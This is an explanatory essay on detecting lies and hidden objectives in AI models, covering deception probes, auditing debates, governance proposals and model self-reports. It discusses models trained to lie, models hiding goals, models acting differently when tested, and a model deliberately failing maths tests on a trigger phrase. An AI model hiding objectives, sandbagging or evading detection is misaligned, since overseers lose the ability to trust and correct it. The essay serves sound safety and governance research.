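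Researchers can change a model's internal state and see what happens to its answers. They can also create test subjects in a way polygraph researchers can't, by training a hundred models to hide something and measuring how often a test detects it.

These advantages have already helped researchers find faults in probes, but they are less helpful for showing that a probe will work on a model that nobody deliberately trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the models they trained to lie probably still resemble models following instructions, and that lying that arises in ordinary training could look different internally. Failure on such test models is therefore a good reason to distrust a probe, but a probe that succeeds on them might still miss lies that nobody trained a model to tell.

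### Why a model may be harder to read

A person has at least one memory of what happened, even if they have told different stories about it. A model, however, can play many characters, and researchers disagree about whether a false statement made in character is a lie.

This is a serious difficulty for claims about what a model as a whole believes. It is less serious for narrow questions, such as whether a model has information about the user's gender while generating a denial that it does. Human beliefs are not always coherent either, since people deceive themselves, but courts still decide whether someone knew that a bill was false.

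People can learn countermeasures against a polygraph, but a developer can also train a model in a way that alters the activations a probe reads, perhaps by accident while trying to make the model more honest. As with the fMRI countermeasures, a detector that worked beforehand may then miss the lie. Developers can reduce this risk by using some detectors only for testing, though training against one detector could still affect another that relies on similar activations.

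Models also change much faster than people do. The National Research Council could combine decades of polygraph studies because the people in them had much the same bodies. Cooney and colleagues had to train new probes for every model, and scores sometimes fell from one version to the next. Validation therefore takes a lot of work, but it is feasible, since the team tested 31 models in one study and could largely automate the process.

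The lack of real cases is harder to fix. Police have plenty of confirmed liars, even if the confirmation is imperfect. Cooney and colleagues say that researchers have no examples of the models they may care about most, highly capable ones with harmful goals. Until they do, they can only estimate error rates for such models by extrapolating from models trained to misbehave. Teams can make the extrapolation safer by having one group build models to evade detection while another tries to catch them, but Cooney and colleagues had not yet done this with their own detectors.

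### Inspecting the model or checking its use

Researchers also disagree about how much regulators should rely on internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They conclude that such rules increasingly call for evidence about things like hidden objectives, but that independent evaluators can mostly examine only what a model says and does. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so their account of the rules is provisional.

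Their main argument is that a model which hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model which never had one. This is correct if the model never reveals the objective in testing, but behavioural tests do provide evidence if it sometimes would. A model that would reveal a hidden objective in 1 per cent of independent tests has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 of them undetected. The argument also applies to probes, because a model whose hidden objective leaves no trace that a probe can detect will get the same scores as a model with no hidden objective.

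Seth and Sankarapu cite the 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the game doesn't show how much the internals helped. The two researchers also rely on the original detection rates for Goldowsky-Dill's probe, which Cooney and colleagues later corrected downwards.

A better example is an experiment on models that reason before answering. Probes showed that a model's internal tendency to refuse a harmful request could drop sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began. Someone who saw only the answer would have missed this.

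Seth and Sankarapu do not think internal evidence is ready to be compulsory. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim about its model with three kinds of evidence: a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace or disable activations to find out which parts of the model produce a behaviour. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce the results in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

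The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means their averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies, a probe that only just met this requirement would catch half of the lies. It could be useful in an investigation, but an all-clear from it would be poor support for a certificate.

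The pilot also covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. Behavioural tests already check refusals fairly well. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that motivated the proposal, which is that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

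Other researchers who want internal evidence also describe large gaps in current methods. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements and finds that these methods fail two. The methods cannot automatically locate the relevant mechanisms in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate explanations into terms that experts in medicine or law would use, with an estimate of how much each explanation covers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

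*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a model's internals should not be the test for deploying it. The paper proposes authorising a specific use, such as a particular task in a hospital, only if it meets all six conditions. The use must have defined limits, outsiders must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the system after release. A named party must be responsible for it, affected people must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing permission.

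They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. Trust in surgeons rests instead on exams, supervision, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence. They also cite an experiment in which consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. Since a system can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, general approval of a model would be weak evidence that it suits a hospital's particular use.

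This argument is persuasive where someone can check the answers. If independent tests show that a system reads X-rays accurately, and the hospital keeps checking its results, doctors may not need to know how it works. A probe with an unknown error rate would be a poor substitute for those checks. But the checks are often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included a planned study of performance after release.

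The comparison with surgeons works less well for a model that might be hiding a goal. The model would have that goal wherever it was used, so it could behave well in a hospital and badly elsewhere. It might also behave differently when tested. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Withdrawing permission after something goes wrong is also a weak safeguard if the first failure is a disaster.

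Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals. They add that understanding a problem does not fix it, citing a medical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals reflected hazards and how well its answers did. But that gap is a reason to look inside if the aim is to detect hidden knowledge, because the activations held information that was missing from the answers.

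The two positions are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for bias, robustness and many capabilities, while Konrad and colleagues accept internal evidence as one source among several. They differ most over a general-purpose model whose developer claims it has no hidden goal. Checking one use at a time is too narrow to prove that claim and current probes are too weak, so neither approach can yet provide the proof to regulators who demand it.

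### When a model's own word could count

A cheaper source of evidence is to ask the model about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes conditions for treating the answer as evidence of an internal state:

- The answer stays the same however someone frames the question, even if the prompt assumes the opposite.
- "I" refers to the system that is answering, and not to a character.
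- Either no stage of training made that wording the model's default, or an experiment shows that the answer depends on an internal state that researchers have identified without relying on such answers.

Šekrst asked small language models whether they were conscious. One of them denied it 59 per cent of the time when asked directly, but 92 per cent when the prompt had already said that it had no inner life. When told to set aside its guidelines, the same model claimed to be conscious in 76 per cent of its answers, up from 8 per cent when asked directly. The phrase "as an AI language model" was nearly 10,000 times more common in the example dialogues used to make it an assistant than in the ordinary text it was trained on earlier.

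Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim. The same reasoning applies when a developer has trained a model to say it has no hidden goal. The models in the experiment had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for much larger ones. The point about where an answer comes from does not depend on model size.

Consistent answers would not be enough, because a developer could train a model to give the same denial under every framing. The last condition is meant to address this, and some evidence suggests that models can meet it in simple cases. Šekrst describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The best models reported the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false positives. A report was therefore good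 evidence that a concept had been inserted, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence that none had been. It is also much easier to test whether a model notices an inserted concept than whether it reports a goal it has reason to hide.

Šekrst would exclude answers that fail these conditions, rather than give them less weight, because readers take such answers for testimony. Exclusion seems right for a safety certificate, whose readers may not know how the developer trained the model, but it would be too strict for an investigation. Auditors can treat a model's confession as Indian courts treat a voluntary brain test, using the evidence it leads to rather than the result itself. If a model says that a certain phrase makes it fail maths tests on purpose, auditors can test it with and without the phrase and compare the scores.
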